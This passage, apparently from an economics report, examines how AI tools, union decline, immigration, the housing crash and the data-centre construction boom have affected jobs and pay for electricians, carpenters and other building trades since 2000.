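Software has reached small trade firms more easily than robots have, because a phone is cheap and doesn't need a clear floor. It mainly affects the time workers spend on tasks around the job, such as driving and paperwork. For example, a heating mechanic might spend five hours of an eight-hour day on repairs, two driving and one on quotes and invoices. If dispatch software plans shorter routes and other software drafts the paperwork, saving an hour in all, the mechanic can do six hours of repairs, or 20% more.

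The firm could then handle the same number of calls with a sixth fewer mechanics, or it could take more calls, which is more likely where customers are waiting. Either way, the tasks that disappear are mostly done by dispatchers, estimators and office clerks. A self-employed plumber who used to write quotes in the evening may now have that time free.

Fault diagnosis is often the hardest part of a repair. An AI assistant that reads an error code, searches the manual and suggests the next test could let a second-year apprentice handle a call that used to need an expert. The best-known field evidence on who gains from such tools comes from office work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced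 agents gained the most, while the best gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

A similar pattern among technicians would narrow the gap between novices and experts. If an expert completes six calls a day and a novice four, the expert is 50% more productive. Raising the novice's output by 30% and the expert's by 5% reduces that lead to 21%. Both complete more calls, but a firm has less reason to pay the expert a large premium.

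Technicians may not follow the customer-support pattern. A support agent can paste in a suggested reply, but a technician still has to reach the compressor, take a reading safely and notice that a wire is scorched. If the technician enters a wrong reading, the assistant will give wrong advice, which a novice is less likely to spot than an experienced technician. A trial could test this by giving the assistant to randomly chosen technicians and comparing repair times, repeat visits and pay by experience. Repeat visits are especially important because a quick but wrong repair counts as a completed call.

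### What AI exposure scores measure

People who call the trades "AI-proof" often rely on exposure scores, which rank occupations by how much of their work AI might do or help with. Microsoft researchers built one in 2025 from about 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot. They matched users' requests to a federal list of each occupation's activities. A job scored high if people often used the chatbot for its activities, and if the chatbot usually completed the requests and could handle a large part of the activity. Roofers and cement masons were among the 40 lowest-scoring occupations.

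Anthropic's Economic Index similarly sorts conversations with Claude models by task. Its first edition, also from 2025, found heavy use for programming and writing but very little for physical work.

Both measures describe what people do with a chatbot. If a plumber asks one to draft a quote, that adds to the count for writing and pricing, which the plumber may be glad to hand over, but soldering a joint isn't counted. The scores don't cover robots, and they can't reliably show whether a tool replaces a worker or makes the worker more valuable.

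A low exposure score also doesn't show whether a job pays well. Dishwashers, hotel cleaners and oral surgeons joined roofers near the bottom of Microsoft's ranking. In May 2025 the median was $17.07 an hour for maids and housekeeping cleaners and $26.65 for roofers, while surgeons earned many times as much. A chatbot can't do any of these jobs, but their pay differs because far more people can clean a room than can operate on a jaw. If office workers who lose tasks to AI retrain as electricians, electricians' relative pay could even fall despite their low exposure score.

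### Electricians and carpenters since 2000

Large-scale displacement of workers should show up in the number of jobs. The table compares the Bureau's employer surveys, though changes in survey methods and job titles can affect the comparison.

| Occupation | Employees, 2000 | Employees, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling mechanics | 197,930 | 409,670 | +107% |
| Electricians | 640,260 | 757,220 | +18% |
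| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 437,140 | 465,840 | +7% |
| Carpenters | 858,890 | 670,090 | −22% |
| Helpers in six building trades | 406,470 | 157,330 | −61% |
| All occupations | 129.7 million | 155.5 million | +20% |

Electricians' jobs have grown almost as fast as employment overall. The household survey also shows this, with 17% more full-time electricians in 2023–25 than in 2000–02 (FRED). Their number fell 30% between 2007 and 2011 but had more than recovered by 2025. Firms would not have needed to hire electricians back if they had replaced them with machines during the slump.

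Helpers lost 249,000 jobs, and automation looks like a more likely cause here because helpers carry, hold and clean up. But the number of construction labourers, who do much of the same work, rose by about 276,000, so employers may mostly have changed job titles rather than the work itself.

Carpenters are the best candidate for displacement by machines among the large building trades, but the timing of their job losses does not fit that explanation. FRED data show 992,000 full-time carpenters in 2000, 1,213,000 in 2005, 669,000 in 2010, 973,000 in 2018 and 757,000 in 2025. Machines that took over carpenters' tasks would cause a steadier decline, whereas a rise of 22% followed by a fall of 45% looks like a housing boom and crash. The number of houses built per employee also did not rise as the number of carpenters fell. Some carpenters may have kept doing the same work as self-employed subcontractors,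 whom neither the carpenter count nor the employee count includes.

Prefabricated roof trusses, nail guns and factory-hung doors have surely saved carpenters some hours. They may also have kept the number of carpenters from recovering fully after 2010. The data can't rule that out, but prefabrication has declined and hours per house have stayed flat, so it is hard to argue that these products were the main cause of the incomplete recovery.

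Electricians' median basic rate in the employer survey rose from $19.29 an hour in 2000 to $30.38 in 2025. Adjusted by the CPI-U, that is a real fall of 16%, while the household survey shows a real gain of 5%. The wide pay bands the employer survey used in 2000 explain some of the difference. If the true median that year was $17.00, the bottom of its band, the real fall was about 4%. Overtime, which the employer survey leaves out, and a larger number of apprentices may explain more.

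Even on the more pessimistic figures, electricians' jobs grew while their real basic pay fell. Heating and cooling mechanics' jobs doubled, while their real median pay barely changed. When machines take over tasks and customers buy little more work, jobs and pay should both fall. Job growth with weak pay suggests that enough new workers entered these trades to meet the extra demand without large raises, or that employers had enough bargaining power to avoid giving such raises.

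## Testing the other causes of slow pay growth

Pay in the building and repair trades has fallen by about a tenth relative to other workers' pay since 2000. If machines took little work from these trades, something else must explain the fall. Half of it had happened by 2005, so any other explanation must account for its timing as well as its size.

### Unions

A union can threaten to call a firm's whole workforce out on strike, while an electrician bargaining alone can only threaten to quit. Union membership fell from 17.5% of construction employees in 2000 to 11.1% in 2025, and from 14.9% to 7.7% of manufacturing employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

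The timing of the decline in union membership fits part of the pay record well. The share of construction workers in unions had already dropped to 13.1% by 2005. It recovered to 15.6% in 2008, probably because the crash first hit homebuilding, where few workers were union members. It fell again after 2017.

Much of the decline in construction's union share came from growth in non-union firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members in 2000* (2001) counted 1.22 million members among 6.67 million private construction employees, or 18.3%, a figure the Bureau later revised to 17.5%. The Bureau's *Union Members* (2026) counted 995,000 among 9.0 million, or about 11%. If unions had kept all 1.22 million members, their share would still have fallen to 13.6%.

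*Union Wage Gap in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Bilginsoy, 2013) describes how non-union contractors took over homebuilding, small commercial jobs and remodelling, then moved into industrial work. Some observers said unions had priced their members out of the market. *Union Wages and Union Decline* (Belman and Voos, 2006) tested that claim for construction and disputed it.

Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density, and Employment*, compiled from the household survey (CPS), puts the pay premium for union members in private construction at 40.8% in 2000 and 38.9% in 2024. This is the premium over non-members of similar schooling, experience, occupation and state. The simple gap in average pay was only 25.6% in 2024, probably because managers and office staff, who seldom belong to a union, raise the non-union average. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unionized manufacturing and construction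 workers get a bigger pay boost* gives a premium of 35.6% for construction and 17.9% for manufacturing.

Multiplying the fall in membership by the premium gives a rough size for the direct effect:

loss of average pay = 6.4 percentage points × 40.8% = 2.6%

That is about $29 a week at the construction and maintenance group's 2025 median, or roughly a quarter of the fall in relative pay. The estimate is 2.2% using the lowest premium since 2000 (34.4%) and 3.2% using the highest (49.7%). The contribution to relative pay is slightly smaller because membership among all workers also fell, from 13.4% to 10.0%. The same calculation for manufacturing gives only 1.3%.

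The calculation assumes that a worker who leaves a union job loses the whole premium. If union contractors hire the most skilled people, some of the premium is a reward for skill, and the true loss is smaller. The calculation also assumes that non-union pay stays the same when unions shrink. If it falls instead, the result could be far too low.

Unions can raise non-union pay in two ways. A non-union employer may pay more to discourage its workers from organising, or workers may use the chance of a union job to bargain for more. For example, if union jobs pay $40 an hour, other jobs pay $28, and one opening in five is a union job, a job seeker can expect $30.40 on average. If only one opening in ten is a union job, that average drops to $29.20, and a non-union employer can offer a little less without losing anyone.

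*The Impact of Unions on Nonunion Wage Setting* (Green, Sand and Snoddy, 2022) estimated both effects by comparing the same industries in different American cities. Average real pay fell by 16% between 1980 and 2010 for workers of the same education, experience, race and sex. Union decline accounted for 38% of that fall. Two-thirds of the effect of union decline came through non-union pay, almost entirely through bargaining. If the same ratio held for construction since 2000, the 2.6% would rise to nearly 8%, which is most of the relative fall.

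Other estimates are lower. Green and colleagues cite Henry Farber, who found at most a small effect on non-union pay after allowing for differences between industries and states. Denice and Rosenfeld's *Unions and Nonunion Pay in the United States, 1977–2015* (2018) uses data on 1.2 million non-union men in 24 occupational groups and nine regions. It finds that a 6.4-percentage-point fall in union membership goes with non-union pay that is 1.7% to 3.3% lower, depending on the method. Adding the direct effect gives a total of about 4% to 6%.

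Published pay figures don't establish how large the effect was. In the construction industry, real median pay adjusted by the CPI-U rose by 14% for non-union workers from 2000 to 2025 and by 4% for union members, which is evidence against a large loss for non-union workers. But the industry figures include managers. In the occupational figures, non-union craft and repair workers earned $570 a week in 2000, and the non-union construction and maintenance group earned $1,017 in 2025, a real fall of about 5%. That comparison is biased towards showing a fall, because only the later group includes labourers.

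### The housing crash

Construction employment peaked at 7,726,000 in April 2006 and had fallen by 2,271,000, or 29%, by January 2011, according to ForConstructionPros' *January Construction Employment Falls for 5th Month in a Row*. Job losses were heaviest in homebuilding. Specialty contractors that work on houses, such as plumbing and wiring firms, expanded their workforce by 29.7% from 2001 to 2006. They then cut it by 32.0% in three years, while heavy and civil engineering firms cut theirs by 14.0% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The impact of the U.S. housing bubble and bust on employment, 2001–09*, 2011).

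The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction employment* reports that 40 of 46 construction occupations lost jobs between May 2006 and May 2010, often with the steepest losses among low-paid helpers. FRED's *All Employees, Construction* shows that average payroll employment was back above its 2006 peak by 2022.

When work is scarce, contractors bidding for the few projects available can hire without offering raises. Carpenters' median pay fell from $662 a week in 2009 to $623 in 2010 and was still $657 in 2013, according to FRED. The wider construction and maintenance group earned $719 a week in both 2009 and 2010.

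Median pay understated some of the damage because the youngest workers left. In the Federal Reserve note *Where Are The Construction Workers?*, Paciorek (2015) found that the number of construction workers under 30 fell by nearly half after 2006, while the number aged 50 and over rose. Because older workers usually earn more, average real income in construction fell by only about 3.5% between 2006 and 2014. It would have fallen by 9% if the make-up of the workforce had stayed the same. Among all adults, income fell by 4%. These are annual incomes, so they also reflect weeks without work.

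Many who lost their jobs never returned. The Census Bureau's *Where Did All the Construction Workers Go?* (2015) followed construction workers who spent more than three months out of work after losing jobs in 2006–2009:

- About 40% went back to their old employer or found another construction job.
- About a third moved to another industry, typically after more than a year without work.
- About a quarter had no recorded job by the end of 2013, though some may have been self-employed or working for cash.

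Fewer beginners replaced them. People aged 19 to 24 made up about 18% of construction hires before the crash and 13% in 2012–13. Across all civilian occupations, employers registered 192,128 new apprentices in 2007 and 79,666 in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship National Results*. Even at the calmer pace of 2002–05, employers would have registered about 230,000 more new apprentices over the five years from 2008 than they did.

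About as many people finished an apprenticeship in 2012 (53,083) as in 2007 (52,109), because training takes years. The shortage of newly qualified workers would have come later, as building recovered. Construction had 480,399 apprentices in 2025, 28% more than five years earlier (U.S. Department of Labor, *Construction*, 2026).

A shortage of skilled workers should raise pay. At the end of 2014 the average construction worker was working the longest weekly hours on record, yet Paciorek found that construction pay was not rising appreciably faster than pay elsewhere. One reason may be that employers could still draw on people outside the trades. Men of the kind who often worked in construction in 2006 were much more likely to be out of the labour force by 2014, though few were over 60. Real pay in the trades rose after 2014, but other workers' pay rose faster.

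The crash therefore explains the poor years after 2009 much better than it explains the whole period. The construction and maintenance group's relative pay was the same in 2014 as in 2005, though Paciorek's figures suggest that the group's pay might have fallen about 5% relative to other adults' by 2014 if the make-up of its workforce hadn't changed. Even so, a crash that began in 2006 can't have caused the fall in relative pay before 2005.

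The boom may help explain that earlier fall. Charles et al. (2016) argue that the boom masked the decline of manufacturing for men without degrees. If men who lost factory jobs moved into construction, they would have held down pay there even as demand grew. This is the ripple effect from automation and imports. But factories were not the main source of recruits, since the Census Bureau found that about half of construction's employment growth during the boom came from workers leaving lower-paying leisure businesses such as restaurants and hotels.

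### Immigration

Foreign-born workers made up 26.3% of the construction workforce in 2024, a record, according to a National Association of Home Builders analysis quoted on a homebuilding website. The same page cites a Harvard estimate that they hold 54% of construction trades jobs in the seven metropolitan areas that issue the most housing permits.

Immigration adds workers who compete for the same jobs, which should lower pay, but it also creates work. Immigrant framers build houses that electricians then wire, and immigrants need homes themselves. Which effect is larger depends on whether immigrants do the same work as existing workers.

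Studies disagree about how immigration affects pay. David Card found in 1990 that the arrival of Cuban refugees in Miami, which raised the city's labour force by about 7%, had virtually no effect on the pay of less-skilled workers. Critics reply that comparing cities hides losses, because workers and firms move between them. In 2003, George Borjas compared workers nationwide by schooling and experience, and estimated that when immigration adds 10% to a group's numbers, the group's pay falls by 3% to 4%.

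Applied to construction, Borjas's estimate suggests that immigration since 2000 cut pay by roughly 4% to 6% at most. This assumes that the foreign-born share of the workforce was ten points lower in 2000 and that no American-born workers left because of immigration, which would mean immigration added about 14% to the workforce. Some American-born workers surely chose other jobs, which would make the effect smaller.

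In a 2012 study, Bernt Bratsberg and Oddbjørn Raaum compared trades within Norwegian construction. Licensing kept most immigrants out of work such as wiring and plumbing but not out of painting or carpentry. Pay grew more slowly in the trades that immigrants entered. The slower growth appeared only when they followed the same workers over time, because people with poor pay prospects left, which raised the average pay of those who stayed.

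American pay doesn't clearly show the same pattern. Carpentry is generally easier to enter than electrical work, yet the two trades' relative pay fell by almost the same amount from 2000–02 to 2022–24. Helpers and other low-paid building workers presumably face the most competition from new immigrants, but they got larger percentage raises than most skilled trades. Immigration may have slowed pay growth in some trades, but these figures make it an unlikely main cause.

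Immigrants also bore some of the losses from the crash. Foreign-born men who were not citizens suffered especially steep job losses, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Construction job losses hit immigrants the hardest*. In *Migration and Local Labor Markets in the Housing Bust*, Cadena and Kovak studied Mexican-born workers, who could leave the worst-hit areas or return home. They argue that without such movement, outcomes for construction workers would probably have varied much more from place to place.

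Immigration enforcement offers a test in the other direction. *Cracking Down, Pricing Up* (Howard, Wang and Zhang, 2025) examines Secure Communities, a federal programme that checked the fingerprints of people under arrest against immigration records. The programme reached different counties in different years, so counties that had not yet joined could serve as a comparison. The construction workforce shrank where the programme began. This need not raise pay for the workers who remain, because a builder who can't find framers builds fewer houses for electricians to wire.

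Immigration enforcement intensified in 2025. In a survey that summer by the Associated General Contractors, 28% of construction firms said enforcement had affected them directly or indirectly in the previous six months, and 10% had lost workers because of actual or rumoured raids. Hourly pay for residential building workers rose by only 1.0% in the year to June 2026, less than prices. If enforcement had mainly caused a labour shortage, pay should have jumped in homebuilding, which relies heavily on immigrants. High mortgage rates were also holding back homebuilding, so this isn't a clean test, but there is no sign yet of the large raises that some supporters of enforcement expected.

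### Contractors, subcontractors and public projects

An employer can also cut labour costs by calling an employee an independent contractor. The firm then avoids its share of payroll tax, and usually overtime pay and injury insurance. Suppose an electrician works 50 hours a week. An employee on $30 an hour, with time and a half for overtime, earns $1,650 and keeps about $1,524 after payroll tax. As a contractor on a flat $32, the same electrician earns $1,600, pays both halves of the tax and keeps about $1,374. The hourly rate is higher, but take-home pay before income tax is about 10% lower.

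Russell Ormiston, Dale Belman and Mark Erlich estimated in 2020 that between 12% and 21% of construction workers in 2017 were misclassified in this way or working off the books. Firms that follow the law may have to hold wages down to compete with those that don't. No comparable estimate exists for 2000, so the effect on pay of any change since then is unknown.

Misclassification can also make published pay look higher. If a firm reclassifies its lowest-paid carpenters as self-employed, wage surveys may no longer count them, and the median may rise.

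Subcontracting is legal and long established, but a chain of subcontractors can also hold down pay. When several small firms bid for each part of a job, the lowest bid often wins, and labour is the cost the firms can most easily cut. Unions also find it harder to organise small crews that change from site to site. The estimate for unions therefore already includes part of any pay loss from subcontracting.

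On public projects, prevailing-wage laws counter this pressure by requiring contractors to pay at least the going local rate for each trade. The federal version, the Davis-Bacon Act, dates from 1931, and many states have their own. Indiana, West Virginia, Kentucky, Arkansas and Wisconsin repealed theirs between 2015 and 2017. In a 2001 study of earlier repeals, Daniel Kessler and Lawrence Katz found that construction workers' relative pay fell slightly afterwards, while the union wage premium fell by more.

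The national effect of the recent repeals is probably tiny. The five states had about 7% of American employees in 2000, so even if repeal cut construction pay there by 4%, the national average for construction would fall by only 0.3%. Some rules have since become stronger. Michigan repealed its law in 2018 and restored it in 2024, and a 2023 federal rule made it easier to set the prevailing rate at one that only a large minority of local workers earn, which is often the union rate.

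### Policy or automation?

The Economic Policy Institute attributes slow pay growth to policy and weaker bargaining power. Its economists Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens estimated in 2021 that high unemployment, weaker collective bargaining and globalisation explained 55% of the gap that opened between productivity and median pay from 1979 to 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, attribute at least half of the changes in relative pay between groups of workers to automation.

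Both estimates could be right, because they are shares of different gaps. Suppose productivity rises by 60%, graduates' pay by 30% and other workers' pay by 10%. The institute is trying to explain why pay rose so much less than productivity, while Acemoglu and Restrepo are trying to explain why graduates' pay rose by 20 percentage points more than other workers' pay. If weak bargaining power held back both groups equally, it could explain most of the first gap and none of the second.

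The institute argues that if machines were replacing workers faster than before, productivity growth should have sped up, but it stayed slow. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker can take the job while adding almost nothing to productivity.

The institute's explanation is the stronger one for building work, because the hours needed to build a house have not fallen. Automation is a much stronger explanation in factories, where union decline accounts for less of the loss.

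Denice and Rosenfeld tried to separate the effect of weaker unions from that of automation by controlling for how routine each occupation's work was. The link between unions and non-union pay remained. They also found it in construction, and estimated that non-union men in the Pacific states would have earned about $180 a week more in 2015 if unions had been as strong as in 1977. But because they measured how routine the work was and not when machines were introduced, their analysis could fail to distinguish a year when a robot replaced half the welders in a plant from a year when it replaced none.

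A better test would follow individual workers in one trade, including those who left it. It would need yearly data on each worker's pay, union status and employer, the machines the employer bought, and how much local customers spent.

The best places to test the bargaining and automation explanations would be those where only union strength or technology changed. If unions weakened in a city but electricians kept the same tools and tasks, a fall in their pay relative to electricians elsewhere would support the bargaining explanation. If a plant bought new machines while its union stayed strong, a fall in its machinists' earnings would support the automation explanation. Where union strength and technology changed together, as they often did, the data can't show exactly how much of the loss each caused.

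The Current Population Survey is far too small to test the other causes, since it collects pay data from only about 20 electricians per state each year. Tax and payroll records cover enough people, but researchers would have to link them to union contracts and equipment purchases.

The table gives plausible effects on pay, mostly since 2000. At their largest, the effects on the building trades add up to about 19%, nearly twice the relative fall they are supposed to explain. The last column shows why they can't simply be added.

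| Cause | Main period | Trades most affected | Plausible effect on pay | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer union members, direct effect | 2000–05 and after 2017 | Building trades; about half as large in factory trades | −2% to −3% | Subcontracting, prevailing-wage laws, automation |
| Union decline, effect on non-union pay | Same years, possibly with a delay | Building and factory trades | 0 to −5% | Same causes, plus immigration |
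| Housing crash | 2006–14 | Carpenters and others in homebuilding | Up to −5% by 2014, partly temporary | Immigration, loss of factory jobs |
| Immigration | Mostly before 2007 | Trades without strict licensing | 0 to −6% | Housing boom and crash, misclassification |
| Misclassification and subcontracting | Whole period | Carpentry, drywall, painting | Unknown, and partly outside the wage surveys | Unions, immigration |
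| Repeal of state prevailing-wage laws | 2015–18 | Trades on public projects | About −0.3% nationally | Unions |
| Automation | Whole period | Factory trades; building trades mainly through displaced workers | Up to about −5% for factory production workers, if Danish results apply | Imports, unions, housing boom |

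## What the AI building boom has done to demand and pay

AI has so far affected the building trades mainly by creating work, because data centres need wiring and cooling. Some electricians on those sites earn far more than the national median. It is less clear whether the boom has raised pay across the trades or only for the minority who work overtime on data centres.

### What a data centre needs

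A data centre is a warehouse-sized building full of computers, with generators, batteries and cooling plant to keep them running. Excavator drivers, concrete crews and steelworkers put up the shell. Electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers and cooling mechanics then fit it out. They work their longest hours at this stage, six ten-hour days a week or even seven twelve-hour days, according to *Data Center Electrician Pay in 2026* (Jones, 2026), a guide from a company that sells hiring software. Smaller crews stay on to test the power and cooling systems before the owner takes over.

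Fore (2026) reported in *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* that a single data centre can need up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction. The largest sites need several times as many. When Meta announced its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, state officials expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. That is roughly one permanent job for every ten construction workers at the peak, and many of the permanent jobs are for server technicians.

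Local electricians can still have work after a data centre is finished. Fred Morrow, who manages a branch of the electricians' union in Wyoming, said that developers there stagger their projects so that one data centre starts as another finishes. He expected this to keep 400 to 500 electricians in steady work, according to *Data Centers Behind Huge Pay For Electricians* (Jean, 2026).

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main American electricians' union, says electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre. Much of that money buys transformers, switchgear and cable, so electricians' share of the workforce is probably smaller than their share of the cost. Carpenters build the moulds for concrete and some interior walls, but data centres need little of the framing and finishing that makes up much of their work on houses.

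### How big the boom is

Spending on data-centre construction was about to pass an annual pace of $50 billion in June 2026, according to the *First Quarter 2026 Construction Update* (2026) from CBIZ, an accounting and advisory firm. KPMG, another accounting firm, calculated that the May figure was a record, up 23% in a year and more than four times its level when the first frontier language model came out.

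Most other building has been weak. Obando (2026), in *Data centers drove all nonresidential spending growth in July*, reported that data centres accounted for all the growth in non-residential spending in July 2026, and that without them spending would have been at its lowest since September 2023. According to the contractors' association AGC, the value of new office and data-centre projects in the first five months of 2026 was 244% higher than a year earlier, while new factory projects fell by 61% and new housing by 20%.

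Jobs have split the same way. In the year to June, non-residential construction added 98,600 jobs (2.0%), while residential construction lost 48,800, according to AGC's *Construction employment increases in June* (2026).

Still, data centres account for a small part of electricians' work. Pigott (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IBISWorld, expected American electrical contractors to take in about $371 billion in 2026. If electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the $50 billion in data-centre spending, it comes to $22.5 billion to $35 billion, or 6% to 9% of the industry's revenue. Even if 8% of electricians worked on data centres and earned 40% more as a result, average pay in the trade would be only about 3% higher, and the median might hardly change.

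This estimate leaves out the power stations and lines that serve data centres. In many areas developers must supply their own electricity or pay for the strain they put on the grid. By the summer of 2026 private power construction was about to overtake factory construction as the largest category of private non-residential building, and KPMG attributed the surge to data centres. The AI build-out therefore employs more electricians than the $50 billion estimate implies, though no official count separates them from other electricians.

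### Pay near the boom and away from it

If data centres have raised pay, it should have risen faster among workers who could work on them than among similar workers who couldn't. The cleanest comparison is within a single trade. KPMG found that pay at non-residential electrical contractors rose by 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, against 2.6% at residential ones, according to 정 (2026), in *대졸 초급 엔지니어보다 더 번다"⋯美서 몸값 높아진 기술직*, a Korean account of a Business Insider article. Prices rose by about 3.3% in the year to March, so real pay clearly rose at non-residential contractors and probably fell slightly at residential ones.

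Some or all of the 4.1-point gap may come from overtime rather than a higher rate for the same work. Industry averages of this kind usually include overtime pay. Going from 40 hours a week to 44, with time and a half for the extra hours, raises average hourly pay by 4.5%, which is enough to produce the whole gap even if no one's base rate rises.

The slump in homebuilding also widened the gap by slowing pay growth for residential building workers. Their hourly pay was growing by 9.4% a year in mid-2024, when data-centre construction was already booming. Growth slowed to 2.1% by March 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Residential Building Worker Wages Remain Soft in Early 2026*, and to 1.0% by June. Real pay fell by 1.2% in the year to March and by 2.4% in the year to June. Competition for workers from data centres evidently hasn't been strong enough to protect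 pay at homebuilding firms.

However, the homebuilders' figures poorly measure what electricians earn on houses. They cover everyone employed by builders and remodellers, including office staff, but leave out specialty contractors, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Wage Growth for Residential Building Workers Continues to Cool*. Those contractors employ most of the electricians and plumbers who work on new houses. The 2.6% for residential electrical contractors is the better guide to electricians' pay, and it is weak too.

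Comparing places gives a more mixed result. The payroll company Gusto found that pay in areas with many data centres was 4.3% higher than in the rest of the country for heating and cooling mechanics and 1.2% higher for welders, but the difference for electricians was not statistically significant, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Hotspots Boost Skilled Trade Pay*. The data probably leave out the large contractors that do most of the wiring in data centres, so the finding is weak evidence about the sites themselves. It is quite good evidence about the small firms nearby, whose electricians seem to have gained little. The premiums for the other trades may predate the boom, since a comparison of pay levels can't show when a gap opened.

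Building costs show a clearer regional pattern. They rose by more than 7% in a year in markets such as Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. But these costs include materials and equipment, which data centres also make scarcer, so wages may not have risen by the same amount.

Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre, shows how a boom can help some workers without raising the going rate. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm there, lost five workers to the site. He told The Texas Tribune that he could afford only $20 an hour, while the data centre paid $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance. Instead of matching the offer, he hired teenagers as apprentices. A local builder said houses now took two months longer to finish.

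The workers who left went from $20 to $35 an hour, a 75% rise. The national median for electricians is $30.38, so their old pay was a third below it and their new pay is only 15% above it. Reports that data centres "double" electricians' pay may therefore reflect low pay in small-town housebuilding as much as high pay on data centres.

If data centres were driving up pay, electricians' pay should also have risen faster than that of carpenters, whom data centres need less. In the household survey, electricians' pay rose by about 9% relative to the all-worker median between 2024 and 2025, and carpenters' by about 6%. Sampling error probably inflated the electricians' gain, and the three-point difference is well within the survey's noise. If the carpenters' gain was real, something other than data centres must have caused it.

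ADP's payroll records, which are less noisy, do show electricians, plumbers and heating and cooling workers pulling ahead of carpenters from 2023. Data-centre construction could explain this, but so could a general shortage of workers in licensed trades. The records run only to June 2025, and the study that describes them, ADP Research's *The building trades* (2025), was designed to examine residential construction. Its industry sample excludes electrical and plumbing contractors, though it identified workers in the four trades by job title.

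ADP also found that median pay in residential construction rose by almost 15% from January 2020 to June 2025, slightly less than the 16% in other industries. Prices rose by about a quarter, so real median pay in the sample fell. Part of that fall is probably due to a younger workforce, since the median age of electricians, plumbers, carpenters and heating and cooling workers fell by as much as five years and younger workers usually earn less.

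Wage rates in construction as a whole show no sign of accelerating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Employment Cost Index shows that construction wages, excluding overtime premiums, grew 3.1% in the year to March 2026, down from 4.3% in the year to December 2025. The March figure was slightly below inflation. A boom confined to one part of the industry could raise pay there without showing up in this average, especially while homebuilding is shrinking.

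Contractors describe a tighter market. AGC and NCCER, a construction training organisation, surveyed the industry in July and August 2026 and got 1,830 responses. According to AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 28% of firms had worked on a data centre in the past year. Among those firms, 58% said data centres had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% reported more pressure on wages. Larger contractors felt these effects most.

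The same survey suggests that data centres are not the only cause of the shortage. Of firms with vacancies for electricians, 81% had trouble filling them, as did 76% of those looking for concrete workers and about three-quarters of those looking for plumbers. About as many firms cut staff as added them, with 37% reducing headcount by at least 5% and 34% increasing it by at least 5%.

In the AGC survey, 55% of firms said they had raised craft workers' base pay by more than they did a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in the official index. The index figure is several months older, and a survey of firms counts a five-person contractor the same as one with 5,000 workers. AGC also uses its findings to argue for more training money and work visas, so its members have some reason to stress shortages. The index better measures what employers paid, while the survey is more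 useful for showing where they compete hardest for workers.

The boom has probably added a few percent to pay at commercial electrical contractors, and more to the yearly earnings of people who take the overtime. The gain for other tradespeople looks small so far. None of these comparisons follows the same workers over time, so they can't separate a higher wage from longer hours or a change in who does the work.

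### The electrician on $280,000 a year

In July 2026, the technology site Wccftech published an article headlined "Data Center Electricians Are Now Earning $280,000 Per Year" (Saleem, 2026). The article was based on a social media post from two days earlier, in which the betting site Polymarket put the figure at "up to" $280,000.

The number goes back to Mike Rowe, the presenter of *Dirty Jobs*, who runs a foundation that promotes trades training. In March 2026 he said at an event held by the investment firm BlackRock that he had met three electricians at a data centre in Plano, Texas, who were all under 30 and earned between $240,000 and $280,000 (Fore, 2026, *TV host Mike Rowe slams schools*). Rowe had toured a data centre in Plano the previous autumn. His post about that tour, *The mikeroweWORKS campaign here in North Texas is working* (2025), quotes a guide who told him electricians in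 Texas were making "$200K a year, and more". He may have met the three electricians on a later visit.

The claim about what data-centre electricians "are now earning" is therefore based on the top of a range for three people, which Rowe reported in a speech. Even if his figures are accurate, they don't show what is typical, because the three worked at a site where employers kept poaching staff from one another, and speeches seldom mention people with ordinary pay.

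Neither of Rowe's accounts gives an hourly rate or a number of hours, but the table estimates what a year like that would take. It assumes 50 weeks of seven twelve-hour days, with time and a half after 40 hours and double time on the seventh day. The $130 daily allowance for food and lodging comes from a Georgia job advertisement that Jones cites.

| Part of the pay | Calculation | Amount in a year |
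|---|---|---|
| First 40 hours a week | 40 × $42 × 50 | $84,000 |
| Overtime at time and a half | 32 × $63 × 50 | $100,800 |
| Double time on the seventh day | 12 × $84 × 50 | $50,400 |
| Daily allowance | $130 × 7 × 50 | $45,500 |
| **Total** | | **$280,700** |

The rate needed is only $42 an hour. At the $35 offered in Abilene, the same schedule would pay $241,500, the bottom of Rowe's range.

On basic hourly rates, which are the fair comparison, this electrician earns 38% more than the national median ($42 against $30.38). The annual total of $280,700 is more than four times the median of $63,190, but it takes 4,200 hours and includes an allowance, while the median covers 2,080 hours with no overtime or allowances. An electrician on the median rate who worked the same schedule with the same allowance would make about $216,000, so long hours and living away from home account for around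 70% of the gap.

Union managers in Wyoming doubted a similar figure, $260,000, that Rowe gave on Fox News. Morrow told Jean that he would "be a hero" if he could get his members that much, and that earning more than $200,000 meant working nearly every available hour. Jerry Payne, who manages another branch, said qualified electricians around Casper averaged about $120,000 "with benefits". If benefits make up about 31% of that, as is usual in construction, the wages alone would be about $83,000.

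In a few places, pay is high without extreme hours. Qualified members of IBEW Local 26, which covers the data centres of northern Virginia, earn about $59.50 an hour, or nearly $124,000 for 2,080 hours. The hourly rate is almost twice the national median, but part of that premium would exist without data centres because it is a union rate in one of the country's more expensive regions.

Claims about people who change jobs are more modest and easier to believe. Paoli (2025) reports in *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* that workers who moved to data-centre projects got raises of up to 30%. However, people usually move only when the new job pays more. If ten electricians look at data-centre work and only the three with good offers move, those three might get an average raise of 25% while the other seven get nothing. Movers' raises are therefore a poor estimate of the boom's effect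 on pay across a trade.

### Who is entering the trades

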